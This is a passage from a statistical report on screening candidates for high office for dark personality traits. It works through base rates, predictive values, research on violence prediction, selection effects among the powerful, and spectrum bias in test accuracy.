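| Average of four or more on the Dark Factor questionnaire | 3% | 20% |
| Psychopathy on all instruments | 4.5% | 27% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder, one symptom harmful | 6.2% | 35% |

The uncertainty within each row is also large. The interval for the prevalence of psychopathy on all instruments is 1.6% to 7.9%, so the chance that a flag is correct could be from about 12% to 41%.

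The broad definitions look better in the table partly because they relabel some false positives as true ones. Suppose a programme lowers the line so that 45 of the 1,000 candidates count as cases instead of 10. Even if the test flags exactly the same people as before, more of its flags will now be "correct", because people with the mildest form of the trait now count as cases. Anyone comparing two programmes by their positive predictive values should first check that both define a case in the same way.

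The table also assumes that the test is equally accurate under every definition, which is unlikely. People just above a lowered line resemble people just below it, so they are usually harder for a test to tell apart. The base rate, sensitivity and specificity should therefore all use the same definition. A company that tests its questionnaire on people who score 30 on the psychopathy checklist cannot combine the resulting sensitivity with a 4.5% base rate from studies that mostly used other instruments.

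A base rate of 1% is still reasonable for the running example because it is close to the estimates from the two stricter clinical definitions. Here it means the share of candidates with a severe form of the trait.

### From the trait to the harm

A screening programme exists to prevent harm, but most people with a dangerous trait will never do anything catastrophic, and some people without it will. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that 1 in 20 people with the trait would do grave harm if given great power, compared with 1 in 500 people without it. The trait then makes grave harm 25 times as likely, a much stronger link than research has found for ordinary violence.

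Of the 10 candidates with the trait, on average 0.5 would do grave harm. Of the 990 without it, about 2 would. Four-fifths of the candidates who would do grave harm therefore don't have the trait, because there are so many more candidates without it.

| | Candidates | Would do grave harm, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with the trait | 8 | 0.4 |
| Flagged, without the trait | 99 | 0.2 |
| Cleared, with the trait | 2 | 0.1 |
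| Cleared, without the trait | 891 | 1.8 |
| All candidates | 1,000 | 2.5 |

Excluding all 107 flagged candidates would remove about 0.6 of the 2.5 people who would do grave harm, or roughly a quarter. That is about one such person for every 180 candidates excluded. A perfect test for the trait would be far fairer, excluding only 10 candidates, but it would remove 0.5 of the 2.5. The imperfect test removes slightly more only because it also excludes 99 people without the trait, who still have a small chance of doing grave harm.

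The test's likelihood ratio shows the same loss of information. A flag is 8 times as common among people with the trait as among people without it, but only about 2.3 times as common among people who would do grave harm as among people who would not, because the test detects harm only through the trait.

The result depends heavily on how often people without the trait would do grave harm. If the rate were 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 500, the 1,000 candidates would include about 0.7 people who would do such harm, and excluding everyone flagged would remove 60% of them. Someone who believes that terrible leaders nearly always have a terrible character will therefore see much more value in screening than someone who blames ideology, fear or bad institutions. Settling this disagreement would require evidence about what people without the trait do with power, which better tests would not provide.

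Evidence of this kind exists for everyday violence. *Personality disorders, violence and antisocial behaviour* (Chow, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combined 16 studies that compared people diagnosed with personality disorders with the general population. Of 76,647 people with a diagnosis, 9.4% had been violent, compared with 2.0% of about 6.4 million others. Violence was more common among people with a diagnosis, but more than 90% of them had not been violent.

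Chow and colleagues put the worldwide prevalence of personality disorders at about 8%. Among 1,000 typical people, then, about 80 would have a disorder. At the same rates of violence, about 7 or 8 of those 80 would be violent, compared with about 18 of the other 920, so most of the violent people would again have no disorder. This calculation probably overstates the share of violent people who have a disorder, because people with an official diagnosis tend to be more severe cases than the full 8%.

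The odds of violence vary widely by type of disorder. They were 7.6 times as high for people with antisocial personality disorder as for the general population, although this is partly circular, since doctors diagnose that disorder largely from antisocial behaviour. For narcissistic personality disorder, which is closer to what a screener of politicians would look for, Chow and colleagues included one study. Its odds ratio was 2.6, with an interval of 1.0 to 6.8, and was not statistically significant.

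Substance misuse also explains part of the link. Studies of antisocial personality disorder that adjusted for it gave an odds ratio of 3.9, compared with 10.8 in studies that did not.

### How well psychologists can predict violence

In *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo reviewed 33 earlier reviews of whether psychopathic people are more dangerous. They defined danger broadly to include reoffending, misconduct in prison, aggression in laboratory tasks and self-reported aggression. Their main estimate, pooled from 10 meta-analyses with about 77,000 participants, was a correlation of 0.284 between psychopathy and dangerousness, with an interval of 0.233 to 0.336.

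A correlation of this size means that differences in psychopathy account for about 8% of the differences in dangerousness. That is a respectable result in psychology, and Gillespie and colleagues call psychopathy one of the strongest predictors of dangerousness among mental disorders. But a measure of psychopathy would be a poor screening test for dangerousness. If the scores of dangerous and harmless people form bell curves of equal width, the correlation corresponds to an accuracy index of about 0.66. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless people, such a test would catch about 25% of dangerous ones, whereas the invented test catches 80%.

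The reviewers also rated 21 of the 33 reviews as low in quality. Twenty reviews focused on offenders and psychiatric patients, and only two dealt exclusively with people outside those groups. The correlation was higher when people rated their own psychopathy (0.335) than when clinicians did so (0.210). This may be because the link is stronger among ordinary people, which would help the case for screening candidates for office. Alternatively, people who describe themselves as callous on one questionnaire may also describe themselves as aggressive on the next.

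Prisons and hospitals usually rely on risk assessment instruments rather than on psychopathy alone. These instruments combine facts such as past offences into a score, or help a professional rate someone as low, moderate or high risk. The standard review from 2012, *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues), covered nine of the most common instruments. It included 73 samples with almost 25,000 people from 13 countries. Of these people, 23.7% offended over an average of about four years.

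The instruments for violence had a median accuracy index of 0.72. When Fazel and colleagues treated a rating of moderate or high risk as a flag, the instruments flagged 92% of the people who became violent, but also 64% of those who did not. The positive predictive value had a median of 41% and ranged from 27% to 60% in the middle half of the samples. Among people rated low risk, 91% did not become violent.

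Fazel and colleagues also reported the "number needed to detain", which is how many flagged people an authority would have to lock up to prevent one from being violent. It is 1 divided by the positive predictive value, and the median was 2. This low number partly reflects how common violence was in these samples, where the median base rate was 32%. A random person from such a sample had about a one-in-three chance of becoming violent, and a flagged person's chance was only slightly higher, at about two in five.

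The same instrument would perform very differently in a group where violence was rarer. The table keeps sensitivity at 92% and specificity at 36%.

| Base rate of violence | Positive predictive value | Number needed to detain |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 40% | 2 or 3 |
| 12% | 16% | 6 |
| 1% | 1.4% | 70 |

The middle row is realistic for some patients. About 12% of people leaving secure psychiatric hospitals are convicted of a new violent offence within two years, according to *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023). The bottom row uses the running example's base rate, at which the flag is almost worthless. Detention is a harsher measure than keeping someone out of office, but the number of people excluded for each one stopped is calculated the same way.

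Fazel and colleagues concluded that the instruments could help guide treatment but that courts and hospitals should not use them as the only basis for detention, sentencing or release. Later reviews have not found a large improvement. Ogonah and colleagues covered 50 studies of 36 instruments, with 10,460 patients discharged from secure hospitals. For the four instruments with enough good data to combine, the accuracy index for violent reoffending ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. Only nine studies reported how many people the instruments classified correctly and incorrectly. In those, the positive predictive value for violent reoffending ranged from 30% to 74%, which is of little use to a hospital that does not know where its own patients fall in that range. The reviewers judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias.

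The tools courts use perform no better. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 studies with 597,665 people. In independent studies with more than 500 participants, the accuracy index ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. For the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, two such studies gave a combined index of 0.62. Most of the studies did not report false positive and false negative rates, so a judge could not use them to work out how often a "high risk" label would be wrong.

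### Why violence is a weak guide to the misuse of office

These studies show how hard it is to predict behaviour from personality, even with thousands of cases to learn from. They are much less useful for estimating how many people with dark traits would abuse great power.

Studies of who gets into fights or returns to prison do not measure the kind of grave harm a head of government can do. In 47 of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed, researchers measured violence mainly through new offences in official records. A head of government who does grave harm usually does it by giving orders. Those orders may be legal, and the leader may also control the police and courts that would record a crime.

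The people studied also differ from those who would be screened. Many were prisoners or psychiatric patients, and the factors that help predict their violence, such as a criminal record or heavy drinking, are rare among serious candidates for high office. *What is malevolence?* describes it as somewhat reassuring that callous people also tend to be impulsive, since impulsive people are less likely to gain power and keep it. But this means that the callous people who do reach the top are probably unusually self-controlled. Gillespie and colleagues had planned to compare how the callous and impulsive halves of the psychopathy checklist relate to danger, but too few reviews reported the halves separately. This is perhaps the most important gap in the research for a screener of powerful people, because the programme would be looking for callousness without impulsiveness.

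Power also changes what a person is able to do. A callous office manager has a boss, colleagues who can complain and little to gain from cruelty. The same person might behave far worse as a dictator, so the link between trait and harm could be stronger among leaders than in any existing study. It could be weaker in a country with strong courts and a free press. Which is more likely cannot be determined from data on prisoners and patients.

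Better data would also be hard to collect. At the invented rates, only about two in a sample of 1,000 powerful people without the trait would do grave harm, and about five in a sample of 100 with it. Researchers would have to test everyone in both samples before they took office and then follow them for years. Until someone does this, the harm rates in any plan to screen the powerful will be guesses, so the people who run the programme should repeat the calculation with several different values.

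## Adjusting the base rate for people who have risen to power

The 1% in the running example is close to some estimates for the general population, but the 1,000 candidates are not a random sample of that population. They wanted power, and other people picked them over their rivals, probably more than once. The share of candidates with the trait will be higher than 1% if people with the trait are more likely than others to get this far, and lower if they are less likely.

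### Treating a career as a test result

Rising to power changes the odds that someone has the trait in the same way as a test result does. A promotion raises them if dangerous people win promotions more often than harmless ones. The calculation is the same multiplication as before:

Odds among people who pass a stage = odds before the stage × (share of people with the trait who pass ÷ share of people without it who pass)

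Imagine 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom have the trait. To become a candidate for a post of great power, a person must seek power, then win a senior position, then keep it. Suppose 10% of harmless people pass each stage, compared with 20% of people with the trait.

| | Have the trait | Do not have the trait | Share with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Seek power | 200 | 9,900 | 2% |
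| Win a senior position | 40 | 990 | 3.9% |
| Keep it | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |

Doubling the odds three times multiplies them by 8, from 1:99 to 8:99. A flag from the invented test also has a likelihood ratio of 8, so someone who has passed all three stages is as likely to have the trait as a random person the test has flagged. If people with the trait were instead half as likely as others to pass each stage, the odds would fall to 1:792 and the base rate to about 0.13%. If they were 20% more likely to pass each stage, the base rate would rise only to 1.7%.

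The ratio for each stage should come from people who have already passed the previous one, because an advantage at an early stage may not continue at later ones. Charm may help a callous person get hired, for example, but if the company hires only charming people, it will not help him much against his colleagues. Someone who starts from the share of psychopaths among managers should also not multiply the odds by psychopaths' advantage in becoming managers, because that would count the same selection twice.

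### When the trait and power are both matters of degree

The stage model needs a ratio for each stage, but researchers rarely report one. They usually report a correlation between a trait and some measure of leadership. A second model can turn this correlation into a base rate. It gives everyone a score for the trait and a score for power, and assumes that both scores follow bell curves and have the reported correlation.

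Suppose that people count as having the trait if their trait scores are in the top 1%, which puts the cutoff 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose also that the powerful are the top 1 in 1,000 people for power, whose power scores average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean. Their average trait score is 3.37 times the correlation between the trait and power, or about 1 standard deviation above the mean if the correlation is 0.3. The cutoff is then only about 1.3 standard deviations above the average powerful person's score, and about 8.5% of powerful people are above it, after allowing for the slightly narrower spread of their trait scores.

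The table gives the result for several correlations and for three degrees of selection.

| Correlation between trait and power | Top 1 in 10 | Top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.07 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 0.07 | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| 0.3 | 3.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

A correlation that makes little difference among middle managers can therefore make a large difference among heads of government. Psychologists would call a correlation of 0.3 moderate, but it makes the trait 19 times as common among people who are each the most powerful in a million.

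The right-hand column is also the least reliable. The model assumes the same correlation at every level of society, but most studies of leadership examine students and ordinary managers. If mild callousness helps a career but severe callousness ruins it, the model will overestimate how common the extreme cases are, and those are the cases that screening is meant to find.

### Wanting power

Some dark traits are clearly linked to wanting to lead. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* (Kennedy, Chan and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis in which narcissism correlated at 0.51 with enjoying leadership and seeing oneself as a leader. If narcissism correlated this strongly with rising to power as a whole, about 24% of the most powerful 1 in 1,000 people would be among the most narcissistic 1% of the population.

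Part of this link comes from the questionnaires themselves. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) describes a narcissism scale that includes the statement "If I were in charge I could get this country moving again." People who agree with it are more or less saying that they would like to lead.

The evidence for other dark traits is thinner. Kennedy and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had compared psychopathy or Machiavellianism with motives for leading. In their own survey of 750 university students in Singapore, those who scored higher on a combined measure of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy were more likely to say they planned to lead, but the correlation was only 0.19. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *Extraverted and lacking integrity* (2026) reports that, in similar research, students and working adults who scored lower on integrity were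 more ambitious about advancing in their careers.

A 2026 study received more attention, under the headline *People with dark personality traits are naturally inclined towards leadership roles*. Du and colleagues measured seven components of the dark traits in 609 undergraduates and asked about their vocational interests two weeks later. Interest in leading and influencing people in business, politics and law had the strongest connections with the dark traits as a group.

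The Holistic News headline *The Dark Side of Leadership Is No Accident* is broader than the findings the article reports. In the study, narcissism and a cynical view of other people were associated with an interest in leadership. But meanness, the component of psychopathy that covers hostility and a lack of empathy, was associated with an interest in technology and mechanical work. Meanness is the closest of the seven traits to malevolence, so the study gives little reason to think that malevolent students are especially drawn to politics. It also measured students' interests, and many of them will end up in careers outside those interests.

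A larger study found a less consistent pattern. University of Copenhagen's *Dark personality levels relate to people's job interests and chosen careers* (2026) describes research on more than 8,000 people in Germany, the United States and Denmark, using questionnaires and official job records. The researchers measured the Dark Factor, the proposed common core of the dark traits. People with high scores were clearly less interested in social jobs such as teaching and nursing, and less likely to have one. In Germany they were more interested in jobs such as manager or salesperson, but this was not generally true in the other two countries.

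These studies suggest that narcissists are substantially more likely than other people to seek power. Callous people are probably only slightly more likely to do so, and the difference may vary by country.

### Winning power

The best evidence on psychopathy is *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019), a meta-analysis of 92 samples. It found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders. Across 46 samples with 32,680 people, the correlation was 0.07 after correction for measurement error (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.10). In the continuous model, this correlation would raise a base rate of 1% to about 1.8% among the top 1 in 1,000.

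Landay and colleagues estimate that the true correlation is between −0.04 and 0.19 in about 80% of settings, which would put the base rate anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%, depending on the setting. The correlation was weakly positive for men and close to zero for women. They also found small curved relationships, so the straight-line model may not hold for people with extreme scores.

The result depends on what counts as becoming a leader. Kennedy and colleagues point out that psychopathic people did slightly better on measures such as rank, speed of promotion and number of leadership positions held, but their peers rated their leadership potential no higher than other people's, and if anything a little lower. Rank is the better measure for estimating a base rate here, because the estimate is for people who hold power, whether or not they deserve it.

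The researchers drew two conclusions from the weak link. In Medical Xpress' *No, we're not all working for a bunch of psychopaths* (2018), Credé rejects the idea that psychopaths fill every executive suite. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms argue that companies are failing to screen out psychopathic men at all. These can both be true, because a correlation near zero means that promotion neither concentrates psychopathic people at the top nor keeps them out.

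For narcissism, Grijalva and colleagues combined 18 samples totaling 3,131 people and found a correlation of 0.12 with emerging as a leader, or 0.16 after correction for measurement error. The corrected figure suits the model better, since a base rate concerns people who have the trait, not people who score high on one questionnaire. It would raise a base rate of 1% to about 3.5% among the top 1 in 1,000.

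Most of these samples consisted of undergraduates, typically in a discussion group that started without a leader, which is very different from competing to run a ministry. The link was also stronger when raters had known the narcissist for less than a week (a corrected correlation of 0.18) than when they had known him for longer (0.09), although the confidence intervals overlapped. In an earlier study that Grijalva and colleagues describe, members of discussion groups found narcissists confident and entertaining after the first meeting, but hostile, arrogant and cold several weeks later. Narcissists may therefore do best where voters or interviewers see candidates only briefly.

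Grijalva and colleagues also found that extraversion could explain the whole link between narcissism and becoming a leader, because narcissists tend to be outgoing and outgoing people tend to become leaders. This explanation doesn't change the base rate among leaders. If groups choose outgoing people as leaders, and narcissism is more common among outgoing people, it will also be more common among leaders, even if nobody was selecting for it.

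A meta-analysis of 163 samples with 510,925 people, reported in Dolan (2025), *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders*, found inconsistent evidence on whether Machiavellians are more likely to become leaders. Followers of Machiavellian leaders described more abuse and burnout. Yet the meta-analysis's lead author, Alexander Marbut, says that Machiavellians are no less likely than anyone else to be placed in leadership roles so, as with psychopathy, there is little sign that selection keeps them out.

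*Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* (Lilienfeld, Latzman and colleagues, 2014) found a stronger association between psychopathic traits and management positions. Its 3,388 participants had read a magazine article called "Wisdom from Psychopaths" and followed a link at the end to a survey. Readers who liked to think of themselves as successful psychopaths may have been especially keen to take part. The association was also strongest for "fearless dominance", a mixture of boldness, social confidence and freedom from anxiety. Researchers disagree about whether boldness belongs in the definition of psychopathy, and a bold person may also be kind.

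Some of the variation may depend on who does the choosing. UBC Sauder's *Why ruthless characters rise at work and why some managers choose them* (2026) describes research in which supervisors with self-serving goals were more likely to hire people with dark traits, often to do "dirty work". *Leadership and the dark triad of personality* reports two surveys and an experiment, with 58 to 189 participants each, in which people who felt unsure of themselves gave more support to leaders with psychopathic traits. An average across many companies in ordinary times could therefore understate a ruthless candidate's advantage in a frightened country or under a corrupt boss.

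### Keeping power and being changed by it

Much less research exists on whether people with dark traits stay in power. *What is malevolence?* acknowledges this, but cites studies linking dark traits to success in business and political careers. Success at one point in time is weak evidence about whether people stay in power, because it reflects both how quickly they rise and how long they last.

Studies of leaders' performance don't help much either. Landay and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between psychopathic tendencies and effectiveness, and Grijalva and colleagues found almost no correlation for narcissism when other people did the rating. If organisations removed bad leaders promptly, psychopathic leaders would be slightly more likely to lose their jobs. But the researchers interviewed by Medical Xpress think companies rarely punish such people, partly because victims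 tend to find another job instead of complaining. Without better evidence, a ratio of about 1 seems reasonable for this stage in a democracy or an ordinary company.

Power may also make people worse. *What is malevolence?* lists the size of this effect among its open research questions. The effect needs separate treatment from selection because it raises the share of dangerous people in office without raising the share among candidates. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates have the trait, all 1,000 eventually take office, and 2% of the other 990 develop it in power. About 30 officeholders now have the trait. A researcher who studied them only at this point would wrongly conclude that selection had tripled the base rate.

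Even a perfect test given before appointment would miss the 20 people who changed later. Finding them would require testing people again in office, when they might have enough power to refuse.

### Counting dark traits among managers

Measuring how common the trait is among people who already have power would avoid multiplying all these uncertain ratios. The best-known attempt is *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010), which studied 203 professionals whose companies had chosen them for management development programmes. It used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the same interview-based scale used to estimate a rate of 1.2% in the general population.

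According to Green Left's *Corporate managers have more psychopathic traits, says study* (2011), nearly 4% of the managers studied reached the threshold for psychopathy, compared with 0.2% of the general population. On these figures, selection has multiplied the odds of psychopathy by about 20. But this factor depends heavily on the rate used for the general population, and falls to between 3 and 4 if that rate is 1.2% instead of 0.2%.

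The sample is also small. Four per cent of 203 is about eight people, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 8%. *Three Nightmare Traits in Leaders* cites a figure of 5.9% from the same study. That figure uses a lower threshold and counts everyone with "potential psychopathy". The companies had agreed to cooperate with the researchers, so they were not a random sample.

The continuous model does not explain why the professionals' average psychopathy score was lower than the general public's, even though more of them had very high scores. If selection simply favoured psychopathic people, the whole bell curve would move up. Companies may instead reject most people with moderately psychopathic traits, who miss deadlines and quarrel with colleagues, while a few extreme cases get through because they are good at hiding these traits. Babiak and colleagues found that high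 scorers communicated well but received poor performance ratings from their supervisors (a correlation of −0.41), yet their companies had put them forward as future managers.

Sanz-García and colleagues' meta-analysis of psychopathy gives a much higher figure for people in organisations. Its three samples from companies and other organisations had a combined rate of 12.9%, compared with 1.9% in the community samples. Taken at face value, this means that the odds of psychopathy are more than 7 times as high in those organisations. But three samples are very few, some of the people in them were ordinary professionals with little power, and differences between the instruments used may explain part of the gap.

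The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, described the evidence that psychopathy is more common in business as tentative, which still seems right. It would be equally hard to defend 12.9% as the base rate for a screening programme and to rule out 4%.

### Measuring politicians

Politicians are closer to the people whom Althaus and Baumann want to screen, but fewer of them agree to take personality tests. *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) found 40 studies of dark traits in political figures. In 80% of them, other people rated the politicians' personalities. Only seven studies (17.5%) involved politicians directly. Half focused on the United States, and most covered Western democracies.

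The largest self-report survey of politicians is in Maier, Dian and Oschatz's *Who Are the "Dark" Politicians?*, which covers 1,632 candidates in German state elections in 2021 and 2022. The paper describes the candidates' levels of dark traits as moderate. *What is malevolence?* finds that the candidates scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a scale from one to five.

The difference between candidates and students could be very large. If it were one standard deviation, a trait found in 1% of students would occur in about 9% of candidates. But the candidates answered a six-item scale made for politicians, so some of the gap may come from the wording of the statements. Students are also younger and better educated than the general population, so they represent it poorly. The candidates had an obvious reason to hide unattractive traits, which would make the true gap larger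 than the measured one. Most people who stand for a state parliament do not win, so the survey is weaker evidence about people who gain office than about those who seek it.

Expert ratings cover people with more power. *Ripping the public apart?* (Nai, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) used ratings of 91 leading candidates, including Angela Merkel, Donald Trump and Narendra Modi, in 40 national elections. Political scientists rated how strongly they agreed that statements such as "tends to be callous or insensitive" described each candidate, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The average scores were 2.8 for narcissism, 2.2 for psychopathy and 2.1 for Machiavellianism.

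All three averages are above the midpoint of 2, but we cannot turn them into a base rate because the same experts did not rate a comparison group, such as teachers or plumbers. Some of the statements, such as the one about wanting attention from others, also describe what running in a national election requires.

The experts may also rate politicians they oppose as darker. Nai and colleagues adjusted the ratings for the experts' political views and found that their main results held up. Those results concerned whether dark politicians are associated with more hostility between voters of different parties. This gives some reassurance about comparisons between candidates, but the adjustment would not correct the ratings if experts think badly of politicians in general.

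### Why famous dictators are poor evidence

*What is malevolence?* treats the number of dictators who seem to have been malignant narcissists (people who combine narcissism with sadism, paranoia and antisocial behaviour) as some evidence that such people rise to power. These cases show that they sometimes do, but not how often, because historians chose the cases for what the dictators did.

Suppose 2,000 people led national governments over a century, and all of the 20 most murderous had the trait. If none of the others had it, the base rate among leaders would be 1%, the same as in the general population of the running example. A list of the tyrants would look the same whether the base rate among leaders was 1% or 10%. To estimate the base rate, a researcher would have to assess a random sample of leaders, including the forgotten ones, without knowing how their time in office turned out.

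### Institutions that filter people out

There is also a case for lowering the base rate. *What is malevolence?* notes that psychopathy, especially its impulsive side, is associated with imprisonment, psychiatric admissions and homelessness, all of which tend to end a career before it reaches high office. Parties and companies also watch people for years before giving them much power, and Grijalva and colleagues' results suggest that narcissists lose much of their appeal as others get to know them. In *Predicting Leader Emergence with Bright and Dark Traits* (2019), student leaders were less Machiavellian than other students, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for traits such as extraversion and dominance.

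If these filters made the correlation between the trait and power −0.07, the base rate among the top 1 in 1,000 would be about 0.5%. Such a correlation is possible for a combined measure of psychopathy, but less plausible for callousness alone, because the filters mostly remove impulsive people. A callous person with good self-control may face weaker competition once the filters have removed his more impulsive rivals.

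The filters also depend on the political system. Most of the evidence comes from Western democracies, and *What is malevolence?* warns that some environments may select so strongly for malevolence that its frequency in the general population barely matters. It gives leadership positions in North Korea as an example, and cites the political scientist Jeff Colgan's argument that revolutions select for ambitious, ruthless leaders who tolerate risk. In such environments, people willing to have rivals arrested or shot have an advantage. If people with the trait were five times as likely as others to pass each of the three stages, a base rate of 1% would rise to 56% among those who passed all three.

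No one has measured such a ratio, and autocracies differ in how their rulers gain power. A hereditary ruler comes to power by birth, so his personality may have had little to do with it, whereas a general who wins a civil war has beaten many ruthless competitors. A single adjustment for all powerful people would therefore be misleading. A programme that screens candidates for a central bank should use a lower figure than one that screens the leaders of an armed movement about to form a government.

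### What a higher base rate does to the results

For candidates in a stable democracy, the evidence on psychopathy supports a base rate of around 2% if the rate in the general population is 1%. Values from 0.5% to 5% are hard to exclude, but a rate near 10% would require a much stronger link between the trait and power than the large meta-analyses have found. The next table applies the invented test to 10,000 candidates at several of the base rates calculated above.

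| Base rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Chance that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13% (half as likely at three stages) | 10 | 999 | 3 | 1% |
| 1% (no selection for the trait) | 80 | 990 | 20 | 7.5% |
| 1.8% (correlation of 0.07) | 144 | 982 | 36 | 13% |
| 4.6% (correlation of 0.2) | 368 | 954 | 92 | 28% |
| 8.5% (correlation of 0.3) | 680 | 915 | 170 | 43% |

The running example keeps its 1% base rate, but a real programme should repeat its calculations for several of these rows. Raising the rate from 1% to 1.8% nearly doubles the chance that a flag is correct, but about seven of every eight flagged candidates are still harmless. Even at 8.5%, more than half are harmless. People who want to exclude flagged candidates have a reason to assume a high base rate, since it makes every flag look more convincing. They should therefore have to cite the studies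 behind their figure.

A higher base rate also makes a negative result less reassuring. The test misses 20% of dangerous candidates whatever the base rate, so the number missed rises in proportion, from 20 in 10,000 candidates at a base rate of 1% to 170 at 8.5%. At 1%, about 1 in 450 cleared candidates has the trait. At 8.5%, about 1 in 50 does, which is twice the rate among untested members of the public.

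## Checking whether published accuracy will hold for the people screened

Researchers measure a test's sensitivity and specificity on a particular group of people, so the 80% and 90% in the running example may not hold for another group. Suppose a company developed a questionnaire by comparing violent prisoners with university students. Most of the prisoners would score far above the cutoff and most of the students far below it, so the questionnaire would misclassify few of them. It could make more mistakes with candidates for high office, few of whom resemble either group.

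### Spectrum bias

Tests make most of their mistakes on people close to the line between cases and non-cases, because every measurement contains some error and a small error can misclassify only someone near the line. A study that leaves out the people near the line will therefore overstate both sensitivity and specificity. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias, because the study covers too little of the spectrum between clearly healthy and clearly ill.

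*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a pregnancy test. The test would look very accurate at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either obviously pregnant or friends and relatives of someone who is, but less accurate in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy.

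They also work out what this could mean for a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. One invented study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and reports that sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. Another tries the same test on a cross-section of the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have an infection, a positive result is right 78% of the time according to the clinic figures, but only 50% according to the population figures. At the running example's base rate of 1%, these percentages fall to 25% and 8%.

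Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, measured the effect using blood samples from 856 people, weighted to represent 4,185 residents of a German county. They compared several antibody tests with a laboratory measure of whether the blood could neutralise the coronavirus. They then removed the 241 samples with intermediate results, leaving only clear positives and clear negatives, and recalculated the tests' accuracy.

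| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, clear samples only |
|---|---|---|
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% |
| The researchers' own test | 89.2% | 98.2% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% |
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% |

Without the ambiguous samples, the YHLO test appeared to miss 4% of positives instead of 15%. Results from the clear samples were also close to the manufacturers' published accuracy figures. Einhauser and colleagues chose the range of samples to remove in advance and ran the analysis only once, so they did not search for a dramatic result. Specificity rose by less than one percentage point for each of these tests, so the bias need not affect sensitivity and specificity equally.

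The size of the bias varies a great deal. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the typical flawed design as comparing "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy". It cites a review of 184 studies in which such designs overstated diagnostic performance threefold. In contrast, *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found that dropping four studies of this kind from its meta-analysis hardly changed the results. But only five studies remained, and the sensitivity could have been anywhere from 59% to 92%.

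The problem also occurs outside medicine. Some American police officers train to recognise which drugs a driver has taken. According to *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, one of the studies supporting this method included only drivers whom other officers had arrested as impaired and who still looked impaired on a second check. In a laboratory study, officers did worse at identifying people who had taken a lower dose of the same drug. The paper uses the term "forensic spectrum bias" for samples of people who are almost certainly guilty.

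Candidates for powerful posts are likely to be hard to classify with a test of dark traits, because many harmless ones are bold, competitive and pleased with themselves, while many dangerous ones are polite and have no criminal record. Candidates in German state elections, for example, rated themselves noticeably higher on dark traits than students did. Suppose the invented test has a specificity of 90% among students, and that harmless candidates score half a standard deviation higher than students on average. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the test will flag about 22% of harmless candidates, or about 215 out of 990 instead of 99. The chance that a flag is correct then falls from 7.5% to 3.6%, even if the test still catches 8 of the 10 dangerous candidates.

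Specificity can also improve in a new group. In simulations by Usher-Smith and colleagues, moving a test from a group where a disease is common to one where it is rare usually raised its specificity and lowered its sensitivity, because fewer of the healthy people and more of the sick people were near the cutoff. A test developed on psychiatric patients might therefore wrongly flag a smaller share of harmless politicians than of harmless patients, while missing a larger share of the dangerous ones. The buyer of a test needs to know who took part in the original study and how severe the cases were. A study of people like the candidates would be better still.

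### Dangerous people whom nobody has caught

To measure sensitivity, researchers need people known to have the trait. In studies of psychopathy, these are often prisoners or psychiatric patients. Althaus and Baumann argue that such people are unrepresentative of the most dangerous individuals. Doctors usually diagnose a personality disorder only when it has caused someone severe problems or a court has forced them into treatment. A callous person with good self-control can avoid both, and has a strong motive to hide what he is like. He may even pose as a selfless visionary, as many dictators successfully did.

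If this is right, a test that catches 80% of imprisoned psychopaths could catch a much smaller share of the people a screening programme is looking for. Better technology would not solve the problem by itself. Althaus and Baumann point out that researchers who wanted to recognise malevolence from brain scans would first need examples of malevolent people. If they used diagnosed psychopaths, they would get a method for recognising the kind of psychopath who gets diagnosed.

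The argument is plausible but hard to test, since people who have escaped detection are missing from the data. Althaus and Baumann quote the journalist Kaja Perina, who says that because most studies use inmates, researchers are "forced to conjecture about the really successful ones". It is also unclear how many people can hide a severe lack of concern for others from everyone around them for decades. Some people who have worked with psychopathic colleagues think such colleagues are usually found out and have to keep moving to new jobs and new friends. A programme could catch these people by checking their histories, but would miss anyone without such a history.

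### How far people shift their answers

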